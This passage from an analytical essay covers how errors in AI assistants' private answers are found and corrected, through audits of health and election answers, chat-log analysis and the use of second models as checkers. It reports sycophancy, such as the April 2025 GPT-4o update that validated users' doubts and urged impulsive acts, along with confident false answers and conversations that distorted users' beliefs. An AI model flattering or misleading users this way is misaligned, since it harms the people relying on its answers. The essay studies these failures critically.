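The grader was again a language model, GPT-4.1. On 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded, its agreement with them was 0.707 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly higher than the physicians' agreement with one another, at 0.681. Both figures are modest, so individual verdicts are less reliable than the overall pattern. When the grader applied a general criterion, "no factually incorrect information", 93.4 percent of overviews passed, but 28 percent of those also contained one of the specific claims physicians had warned against. Like the code reviewers whom Braz and colleagues told to look for a vulnerability, the grader found more problems when it was told what to look for. Patients reading alone usually don't have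 that guidance.

Agnoli and colleagues found essentially no relationship between how well supported an overview was and how accurate it was (a correlation of 0.01), though they had expected well-supported overviews to be more accurate. Overviews with no sources scored about as well on accuracy and completeness as those with sources. The researchers suggest that Google's model may write largely from what it learned in training and then find pages to match, though they can't confirm this from their data. If so, correcting a public page would not reliably correct the answers that cite it. For example, if an editor changed "daily" to "weekly" on the methotrexate page, the overview might still link to the page and give the wrong interval.

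Readers will rarely notice such mismatches. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38 percent. This is some evidence for Magnus's expectation that people who want a quick answer will not check it.

### Voting and news

Election rules are a harder test than most medical facts because they differ between states and can change from one election to the next. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, tested six assistants on the rules of ten US states. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes the 2,400 answers the institute collected, half in English and half in Spanish. Three quarters answered ordinary voters' questions, and the rest answered leading questions built on false or disputed claims. Researchers first wrote out the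 full correct answer to each ordinary question from official sources. A language model then flagged possible mistakes, and seven analysts made the final judgments.

In English, 71 percent of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16 percent were incomplete or unclear, and 12 percent were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 percent accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61 percent. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 84 percent, but with 150 English answers per model, the difference between it and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

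The most useful finding for error correction is that different companies' assistants made the same mistakes. In Arizona, a voter whose ballot signature doesn't match the one on file has a few days after the election to fix the problem. Five of the six models gave the limit as five business days, which was the old rule and would have put the deadline on Tuesday, November 10. The 2026 limit was five calendar days, so the deadline was Sunday, November 8. A voter who checked ChatGPT against Claude would often have found the same wrong date in both. All six models also gave an outdated rule on misdated ballot envelopes in Pennsylvania, in at least one of the two languages. De la Fuente and colleagues blame a lack of current information that is easy to find, and advise election officials to remove stale pages and old PDFs from their websites.

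Fixing public pages may help more with elections than with health. Only a third of the election answers without citations were complete, while health overviews did about as well without sources as with them. This is probably because a model can learn stable medical facts in training but has to look up a deadline that changed last year.

Other audits of election answers reported quite different error rates:

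- Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions on various news topics to four chatbots, found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of the election answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).
- Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm working for a nonprofit, tested seven chatbots in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, gives 13.9 percent of answers on voting logistics as outdated or inaccurate and 5.9 percent as likely to mislead a voter. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.
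- The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026. They had improved over time, but fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website.

These audits used different questions and different definitions of an error, so their rates can't show whether chatbots improved during the year. The institute's figure for English is 12 or 29 percent, depending on whether an incomplete answer counts as a failure.

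AI answers about the news have similar problems. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published one of the largest audits of these answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 2,709 answers in May and June 2025. A group of 271 journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them, and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent.

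This figure is also easy to misread because it includes sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, and included missing links and links to pages that did not support the claim. Significant inaccuracies affected 20 percent. Gemini raised the average considerably, with serious sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 25 percent. The broadcasters were also judging companies that use their journalism, often without permission, and had asked each assistant to use the broadcasters' stories where possible. However, they chose ordinary questions that audiences had asked, and project teams checked every significant problem the journalists recorded. Facts that were still changing caused the most trouble. Leaving sourcing aside, 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake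 had a significant problem, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

### When the same question gets different answers

Auditors can more easily establish how often the facts in an answer are wrong than how much they vary from one user to another. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each prompt only once, with no account, memory or earlier conversation, and warn that a second run could have produced a materially different answer. The broadcasters started a new chat for every question, and both Xu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues used browsers with no history. These choices keep personalization out of the results, so none of the four audits can measure how stored memory affects an answer.

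Hu and colleagues repeated their searches from five locations and found no significant difference in the overviews. They also asked some questions in three forms, for example whether infants can have juice, whether it is safe for them and whether it is unsafe. Across 118 such sets, they found no sign that overviews stressed benefits when the question was worded positively or harms when it was worded negatively. But they were grading the emphasis of each answer, so they could have missed a change in a number or a condition.

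The leading questions in the election audit had little effect either. The six models endorsed the false or misleading claim in 11 of 600 answers. Most of these claims concerned well-known controversies that fact-checkers had already covered, so the models may do worse on a new or local rumor.

Language made a much larger difference. When the institute asked its ordinary questions in Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55 percent, from 71 percent in English. About two thirds of the drop came from omissions, such as a missing deadline, rather than false statements. Only 42 percent of the Spanish answers about whether people can vote by mail in their state were complete, 35 percentage points fewer than in English. A voter who asks in English could therefore get usable advice while a neighbor who asks the same question in Spanish does not, and neither would be likely to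 see the other's answer.

How a question was framed also changed which facts the answers included. Utah asks mail voters for four digits of an identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the institute asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. In 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the digits and 4 of those explained the signature check, so a voter who didn't already know about the rule was unlikely to learn of it.

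Chatbots' answers can also depend on the opinions users reveal, at least when users ask for advice. Before Hungary's 2026 election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe gave chatbots sets of political beliefs matching those of Hungarian parties. When the beliefs matched the Tisza Party's, the chatbots rarely mentioned Tisza and gave other parties too much prominence. The test covered only voting advice, so it does not show whether a user's politics would affect which polling date a chatbot gives.

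Researchers could use the method that Hannák and colleagues used for search to test how stored memories affect a chatbot's answers. They would give two accounts the same memories and a third account different ones, then send all three the same question. Differences between the two matching accounts would show how much answers vary by chance. Because a chatbot picks its words partly at random, its answers would vary more than a list of links does, so one round would prove very little. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a memory that raises the error rate from 10 to 15 percent, researchers would need to grade roughly 700 answers with the memory and 700 without it.

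Repetition also helps auditors find rare faults. If an assistant gives a wrong dosing interval in one reply out of a hundred, an auditor who asks once has a 1 percent chance of seeing the error, and one who asks about 300 times has a 95 percent chance. An audit that asks 1,800 questions once each can estimate the overall error rate quite well and still miss most of the rare faults in individual questions.

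### Auditors in place of readers

Audits are best at finding errors that appear in nearly every reply. An auditor who has a checked answer can find such an error with one query, replacing the thousand or so readers in the detection model. The audit of the Arizona deadline used six queries in each language, and it found the mistake without relying on voters to notice it or opening anyone's private conversations.

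Auditing can also make private answers public. Agnoli and colleagues permanently archived the overviews they collected, and Xu and colleagues released their data. Anyone who doubts a grade can read the answer and dispute it, which is normally impossible when only one user saw the answer. The institute shares all its answers with researchers on request.

But auditors find errors only in answers to questions they think to ask. The institute covered ten states, which it chose partly because their rules had recently changed. About half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sports, and only 74 of their overviews were on health. Watch enthusiasts corrected the release date of an old Casio on Wikipedia, and no auditor is likely to ask about that. Real users have such knowledge, and they also ask about rare diseases, small towns and unusual legal situations that a test of a few thousand questions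 leaves out.

Most audits also use single questions from a user with no history. Real users tell assistants about their symptoms and families, ask follow-up questions and push back when they dislike an answer. De la Fuente and colleagues call their results a best case partly because longer conversations might draw a model toward the user's view. They also accessed five of the six models through developer APIs, which may lack safeguards present in the consumer apps. Studies of real conversations can fill some of this gap, but they need access to private data.

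Audit results go out of date quickly. By the time the broadcasters published their report in October 2025, about five months after collecting the answers, OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Yet the EBU was still citing the 45 percent figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Automated grading is much faster. The health audit, which used it, collected its overviews in mid-September and appeared in October, but its grader disagreed with people on about one statement in five. Auditors could use such a grader to repeat a fixed set of questions every week and bring in experts only when the answers changed.

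Companies don't have to fix the errors that audits find, though assistants have improved between audits. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent between the first round and the second, but the BBC can't tell how much of that was a response to its criticism and how much came with newer models. An October 20 update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now drew on voting information from Democracy Works, a group that compiles it with state and local officials. Auditors had asked for this kind of remedy, but OpenAI adopted it voluntarily, and the partnership was already under way when the institute published its findings in September.

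The EBU contrasts this with news organizations, which also make mistakes but have procedures for acknowledging and correcting them. An auditor who finds a wrong deadline can report it to the company and publish the finding, but has no way to reach the voters who have already received the wrong date.

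## Errors found in chat logs and correction by the provider

Stored chats contain what people really asked, the replies they got and any objections they made, whereas auditors make up their own questions. A provider can read all of these chats, at least by machine. If it can find the mistakes that users miss and fix them for everyone, private answers may not need many readers to check them.

### A hundred thousand conversations

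Outsiders seldom see real chats. The largest public collection is WildChat, which has about 1.04 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations without identifying details. People who accepted those terms may well have withheld their most private questions, including medical ones.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT, after removing explicit or adversarial ones and those in which ChatGPT refused at once. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, labeled each conversation and found a failure in 63 percent. In 79 percent of the failed conversations, the failure was *invisible*, meaning that the user showed no sign of noticing a problem. In 12 percent it was visible, because the user complained, corrected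 ChatGPT or repeated the request. The other 9 percent were mixed. For example, a user might correct a wrong fact but not notice that ChatGPT had ignored one of their requirements.

The labeling had two stages. First, three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) checked each conversation turn by turn for 63 signals, such as ChatGPT contradicting itself or the user expressing frustration. Claude Opus then read a short report of these signals, without the conversation itself, and decided whether there had been a failure and what kind. To check the labels, GPT-5.4 also did the second stage for 10,000 conversations. The two models agreed 94 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they worked from the raw conversations instead, they agreed 86 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.62.

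Potts and Sudhof chose the two-stage method because it gave higher agreement. But two models that read the same summary will tend to agree whether or not the summary is right. The gap is largest for some of the most common types of failure:

| Type of failure | Kappa when both models read the same report | Kappa when both read the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Walkaway: the user leaves without getting what they needed and without complaining | 0.81 | 0.16 |
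| Silent mismatch: a plausible answer to a different question | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Confidence trap: a wrong answer, stated with certainty, that the user accepts | 0.92 | 0.51 |

The most common type was the walkaway, where the user stops typing, and the models barely agreed on it when they read the conversations. This is understandable, since users who got what they wanted also stop typing. In the first stage, kappa was only 0.49 for whether ChatGPT had made a factual error. All these figures measure agreement between models, not how often a knowledgeable person would have agreed with them.

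### What the 79 percent measures

"Failure" here includes vague or off-target replies, so the 63 percent figure does not count only false statements. The confidence trap is the type of failure closest to the case of the patient who reads "daily" and believes it. It was one of the three most common types, each of which appeared in more conversations than all the visible failures combined. It therefore appeared in more than 7,600 conversations, or at least one in 13.

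The invisible share also depends on whether users wrote back. In 63 percent of the conversations (coincidentally the same as the failure rate), the user sent only one message. Someone who spots a bad answer and closes the window counts as not having noticed. In longer conversations, the invisible share of failures was 50 percent. If practically every failure in a one-message conversation counts as invisible, about 36,000 of the 49,000 invisible failures came from such conversations. The 79 percent figure therefore largely reflects how seldom people write back. Even so, 50 percent is high, because those users wrote back and could have complained.

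The ChatGPT models in WildChat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date, so Potts and Sudhof sent 2,000 of the one-message prompts to GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent for the original replies to under 10 percent for the newer models. Most of the remaining failures were invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new replies. The fall in the failure rate is more informative, though Claude Opus was now grading itself and models about as capable as itself, and could easily have missed mistakes it would also make.

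The 41.7 percent is also puzzling, because the calculation above implies that about 57 percent of all one-message conversations failed, and a random sample of 2,000 should come within two or three points of that. The exact rates are probably less reliable than the general finding that users let many failures pass.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. A programmer can run the code and see an error message, and often knows enough to dispute a wrong answer. The confidence trap was associated with questions of fact. Potts and Sudhof suggest worrying most about subjects with few visible failures, because users are not catching the mistakes in them.

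### How a provider could replace the crowd

If the labels are roughly right, software found tens of thousands of failures that users had not objected to. Wikipedia's patrollers can't find such failures when a claim looks plausible, and they have only the public pages. A provider can search all the conversations it has stored, so it can match a complaint in Spanish about "cada día" with one in English about "every morning" and fix their common cause.

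A provider could also act on news that no user has heard, such as a paper's retraction. It could search its stored replies on the day of the retraction for any that relied on the paper, whereas Wikipedia's editors often took years to deal with citations to retracted papers.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has shown that such searches can find rare patterns. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software called Clio to analyze 1.5 million Claude conversations and summarize groups of similar ones, so that the researchers could study patterns without showing anyone's raw chats. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so someone reading chats one at a time would take a long time to notice the pattern.

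The quickest way for a provider to fix a fault is to change the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. It can also go back to an older model or train a new one. In the final stage of training, the model writes many replies, the provider scores them with *reward signals* (whether the reply is correct, safe and liked by users), and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Before release, the provider runs evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and has experienced staff try the model by hand. The provider then gives the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

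User complaints can become part of a provider's evaluations. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, and found that its individual claims were 33 percent less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2. Its full replies were only 18 percent less likely to contain an error, and this is the relevant figure for someone who needs the whole answer to be right. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged. On prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, it made 52.5 percent fewer invented claims than GPT-5.3 Instant. The safety document for GPT-5.6 has a section on results for flagged cases, so such tests seem to have become routine.

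The relative figures don't measure how many answers are still wrong. They are also fair only if both models answered the flagged prompts afresh, since a one-off error would usually disappear on a second try with either model. A test built from flagged conversations contains only errors that somebody noticed, so it omits the confidence traps unless staff or software find them separately.

A provider can correct errors without waiting for complaints. In an October 2025 update, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, and reduced the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. The experts supplied knowledge that a user in crisis could hardly be expected to contribute, and because the update changed ChatGPT's default model, it reached a very large number of people at once.

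### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one failure and its repair in unusual detail. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time.

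The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they knew the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole episode lasted about five days, while Grokipedia took two weeks to correct one entry.

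But the same feedback system had helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. It believes that this and several other changes, each of which looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The evaluations before release looked good, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the new version "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the A/B test liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

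The company let the approval of ordinary users outweigh the doubts of people who knew more about how the model should behave, whereas on Wikipedia one editor with a good objection can remove a sentence that thousands of readers have accepted. The company has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with the model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B test results are good.

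Outsiders helped hold the company to account. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the behavior contradicted the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and warns against sycophancy. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, had criticized the company's first statement as "relatively thin" and compared the fuller second one to a good report on a service outage. Both men could comment because so many people had encountered the problem and because the Model Spec was public.

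A wrong drug dose would be much harder to detect than the sycophancy, which affected conversations on all sorts of subjects and so could show up in overall usage and feedback within days. If 10,000 people a week had received the wrong dosing interval for methotrexate, they would have made up one in 50,000 of ChatGPT's users, too few to change any average noticeably. To find an error like that, the company would have to search for it or sort complaints by subject.

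### Silent users and errors that please them

Few people rate replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated only 0.6 percent of turns, and 2 percent of conversations had any rating. If methotrexate patients rated replies as often, 10,000 wrong answers would receive about 60 ratings. Many of those could be thumbs-up, because the patients would think they had been helped.

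Software can detect more feedback by reading users' follow-up messages. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of each one, and it found a positive or negative signal in about 8 percent of turns, 13 times as many turns as users rated. Its labels matched human judgments 75 percent of the time. But tone doesn't reliably show whether an answer is correct, because people can be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand or pleased with a wrong one. The users were also professional developers working with code, where users are best at noticing mistakes.

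It is hard to tell from a user's silence whether an answer was right. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts positive feedback at 1.25 percent of user messages, because satisfied users often leave without comment. People who have given up or who believe a wrong answer often do the same. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) likewise reports that negative feedback is common in the later turns of WildChat conversations and positive feedback is rare, and describes such feedback as a noisy signal for training.

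Even an explicit correction can mislead a provider. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) examined how older models responded when a user suggested a different answer to a multiple-choice question. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 99.8 percent of correct suggestions when its own answer was wrong, but it also accepted 47.6 percent of wrong suggestions when its own answer was right. GPT-4o accepted only 8.3 percent of those wrong suggestions, but it rejected about a fifth of the correct ones. A provider that counted every "you're right, I apologize" as a caught error would therefore record some correct answers as mistakes.

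User feedback can favor errors, which makes it dangerous to rely on. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. These ratings came only from users who chose to give them, so the pattern may not hold for everyone. They also identified about 50 conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of these users kept their false beliefs, and a few thanked Claude.

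Careful evaluators can also miss errors. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and structure and accepted wrong answers that were well-formed. A patient who hasn't been asked to evaluate an answer will probably be no better at spotting errors.

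The provider also has a more direct commercial reason to fix errors that annoy users than errors that nobody notices, because it wants users to come back. Nam and colleagues found that developers who expressed more negative feelings were less likely to return, though the correlation was only 0.15. The company's reasons to fix unnoticed errors are its reputation, the risk of lawsuits and the conscience of its staff. Those may be enough for errors about drug doses, but nobody outside the company can tell how it ranks one unnoticed error against another.

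### Corrections without a record or a notice

Wikipedia's edit history makes each correction public. Providers mostly publish overall improvements, such as the 37.3 percent fall in inaccurate claims, without listing the answers they have corrected. OpenAI did not even announce the GPT-4o update, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admitted that it had not said enough in its release notes.

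OpenAI corrects its own documents in public. On September 22, 2026, it revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test because it had set up the earlier test wrongly, and it recorded the change in a dated list in the model's safety document. A researcher who quoted the old scores can look up the change, but a patient who got a wrong dose from the same model has no similar record to check.

Without such a record, outsiders can't tell whether a provider has removed the cause of an error or only blocked the reported wording. Magnus had this worry about chatbots that stop giving an answer after it has been ridiculed. Other companies can't learn from the correction either. Five of the six assistants in the election audit gave Arizona's old deadline for fixing a ballot signature. If one provider had found this error and published it, the others could have checked their own answers the same day.

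The provider's fix protects people who ask later, but it doesn't reach those who already received the wrong answer. In the example of pooled complaints, 50,000 patients have read "daily" by the time the provider acts. The wrong replies stay in their chat histories, where they may look them up again. OpenAI's two statements on GPT-4o describe how the company restored the old model and how it would change its testing. Neither mentions contacting people who had received bad advice during those five days.

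In some cases, the provider could notify people. It would search its stored replies for the faulty claim, have someone check a sample of the matches, and message the accounts concerned or place a warning above the old reply. It couldn't reach people who had used the assistant without an account, and it might have deleted some of the chats. A careless search would also cause harm. If a search for "daily" also matched "weekly, never daily", the provider would alarm patients who had the right dose.

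How useful a notice is depends on how long the user keeps relying on the answer. Methotrexate patients take the drug for years, so a warning that arrives a few days late could still save a life, but a notice to voters is too late once the polls close. Notices would be most useful for errors that users are unlikely to discover on their own, like the false beliefs in the 50 conversations that Sharma and colleagues found. But a notice tells thousands of people that the company gave them dangerous advice, so providers may not send many voluntarily.

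### A second model as a second reader

If people don't notice errors, a provider or a user could ask another AI model to check each answer. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Suppose that one model is wrong with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, and that the correlation between their errors is ρ, where 0 means no relationship. For two models judging whether the same claims are true, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept a false claim as

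p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies in 400 cases with known answers. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time. At an error rate of 8 percent, two models with independent errors would both be wrong in about 0.6 percent of cases. The models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as that, or in about 5 percent of cases, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A second model would therefore catch only about 40 percent of the first one's errors, instead of the 92 percent expected with independent errors. By the paper's measure, three such judges are worth about 1.4 independent ones.

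Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues used readings of models' internal activity to compare pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. Mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell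 only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading that activity, that share rose slightly.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material caught 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together caught 56.7 percent. The second model may simply have been a better reviewer, since two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair. The mixed pair still missed more than two in five errors, though both reviewers had been asked to look for them.

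*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models overlapped by 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. Whether that is low depends on how often the models were wrong, because models that make more errors share more of them by chance. If overlap means shared errors as a share of all errors made by either model, two independent judges would overlap by about 18 percent if each were wrong 30 percent of the time, but by only about 4 percent if each were wrong 8 percent of the time.

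A provider could have a group of models raise an alarm when they disagree, instead of taking a vote. In the tests by Nee and colleagues, a vote among seven older models was right 88.6 percent of the time, while the best model alone was right 95.3 percent of the time. But at least one of the seven had the right answer to 99.8 percent of the questions, so nearly every error would have caused a disagreement. There would also have been many false alarms, because the weakest model was wrong on more than a third of the questions and would have set off an alarm on nearly all of those.

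Models' answers can also reveal some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether one number is larger than another and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, both have made a mistake. The check misses errors when the models are consistently wrong. If two models wrongly accept that a drug is taken daily and reject that it is taken weekly, their answers are as consistent as correct ones, and someone still has to check the drug's label to find the error.

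## The decline of public question-and-answer sites

Private AI answers could cause harm beyond their own mistakes if they draw people away from the public sites where readers correct one another. The best records of such a change come from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Anyone can read a question there, post a rival answer, vote on the answers, or comment that a solution no longer works in the latest version. A programmer who has the same problem two years later finds the answer and the objections to it on one page.

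Few people now ask anything there. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, took these monthly counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real fall is probably steeper. But the decline began long before ChatGPT. Many programmers blame the earlier decline on the site's quick closing of questions and rough treatment of beginners.

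### How much of the fall ChatGPT caused

Posting on Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT's release, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate ChatGPT's effect. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) therefore compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. They chose the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because ChatGPT was not officially available in Russia or China. They chose Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow because the free ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. They measured how much posting on Stack Overflow changed after the release and subtracted the change on the other sites over the same weeks.

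Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months. Relative to the comparison sites, the fall averaged 15 percent over the period and reached about 25 percent by the end of April 2023. The researchers consider 25 percent a lower bound because ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites too. These figures cover both questions and answers. For questions alone, the average fall was 10 percent, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

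Experienced users cut back more on answering than on asking. This matters for correction because the people who answer are the most likely to spot a mistake. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering earns less recognition when fewer developers see it. Zhang and Zhu gave a similar explanation for the drop in contributions to Chinese Wikipedia after the block.

By May 2024, weekly posts had fallen to 30,000. The researchers could not extend their comparison that far, because by then Russian and Chinese users had good models and the models had become better at mathematics. So no one has a comparable estimate for the later, much larger fall. The earlier decline can't explain that fall. If questions had kept declining at their average pace from 2014 to 2022, Stack Overflow would still have received about 66,000 questions in September 2026.

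Stack Overflow also lost readers after ChatGPT's release. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) estimates that by March 2023 the site's traffic was about 12 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, or a million fewer visitors a day. The estimate compares Stack Overflow with a mix of other popular websites whose traffic had closely tracked its own before the release. The researchers found no decline in posting in Reddit groups on the same topics, which they credit to stronger social ties among Reddit's users, but their data cover less than four months after the release.

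### Who stopped posting

Researchers disagree about which users left. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of the accounts asking questions rose, which suggests that newer users were leaving. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell least among first-time posters, by about 8 percent, compared with more than 20 percent among people who had posted between 1 and 100 times and about 15 percent among those who had posted more. Part of the disagreement may arise because one study measured account age and the other counted previous posts, and someone can open an account years before posting anything.

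Later studies also disagree about which users are leaving. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a preprint by Du and colleagues on seven communities in Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. On the sites whose questions AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half, while the committed regulars barely changed. But The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that a University of Auckland study of 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors found high-reputation users withdrawing at an accelerating rate. Losing experts would weaken error correction immediately, while losing newcomers would weaken it later, when the current experts leave and nobody has learned enough to replace them.

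### Fewer questions are not the same as worse answers

Many of the posts that disappeared may have been of little value to other readers. If a programmer asks a chatbot a question that Stack Overflow's users settled in 2015, the site loses very little. Neha Sharma and Simin Li found that posts on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent after ChatGPT's release, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* Within seven months, novel questions made up 40.9 percent of posts, the highest share since at least 2020.

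The remaining posts did not get noticeably worse, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the votes that posts received. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports that the number of questions with an accepted answer, one the asker has marked as solving the problem, fell by 26 percent. This count measures volume and would fall in the same way if every answer were perfect. The archive of roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers also remains, and PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* notes that counts of new questions do not measure how many people still read it.

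However, the archive is getting older, and a correct answer from 2019 can become wrong when a new version of the software comes out. Someone then has to notice and add a warning, and none of these studies measured how long this takes. A researcher could list software releases that broke popular answers and measure how long each answer stood without a warning, much as Shi and colleagues timed Wikipedia's response to retracted papers. This would show whether errors have survived longer since 2022. If they haven't, the site can still correct its old answers even though it receives fewer questions.

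### Wikipedia's readers and its crawlers

There is less evidence of a decline on Wikipedia. Lyu and colleagues found that people read and wrote less there in subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute for the site, according to *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026).

Total traffic is a poor guide to human readership, because AI companies and others use crawlers, programs that download pages in bulk. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published in April 2025. Crawlers accounted for 65 percent of its most expensive traffic, and bandwidth for downloading images, video and other media had grown by 50 percent since January 2024. Wikipedia's servers can therefore get busier while fewer people read the articles, and crawlers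 do not correct the errors they copy, such as a wrong methotrexate dose.

Wikipedia relies on a fairly small group of editors, so the earliest sign of weaker error correction would probably be a fall in the number of new editors who are still active a year after their first edit.

### A model of knowledge collapse

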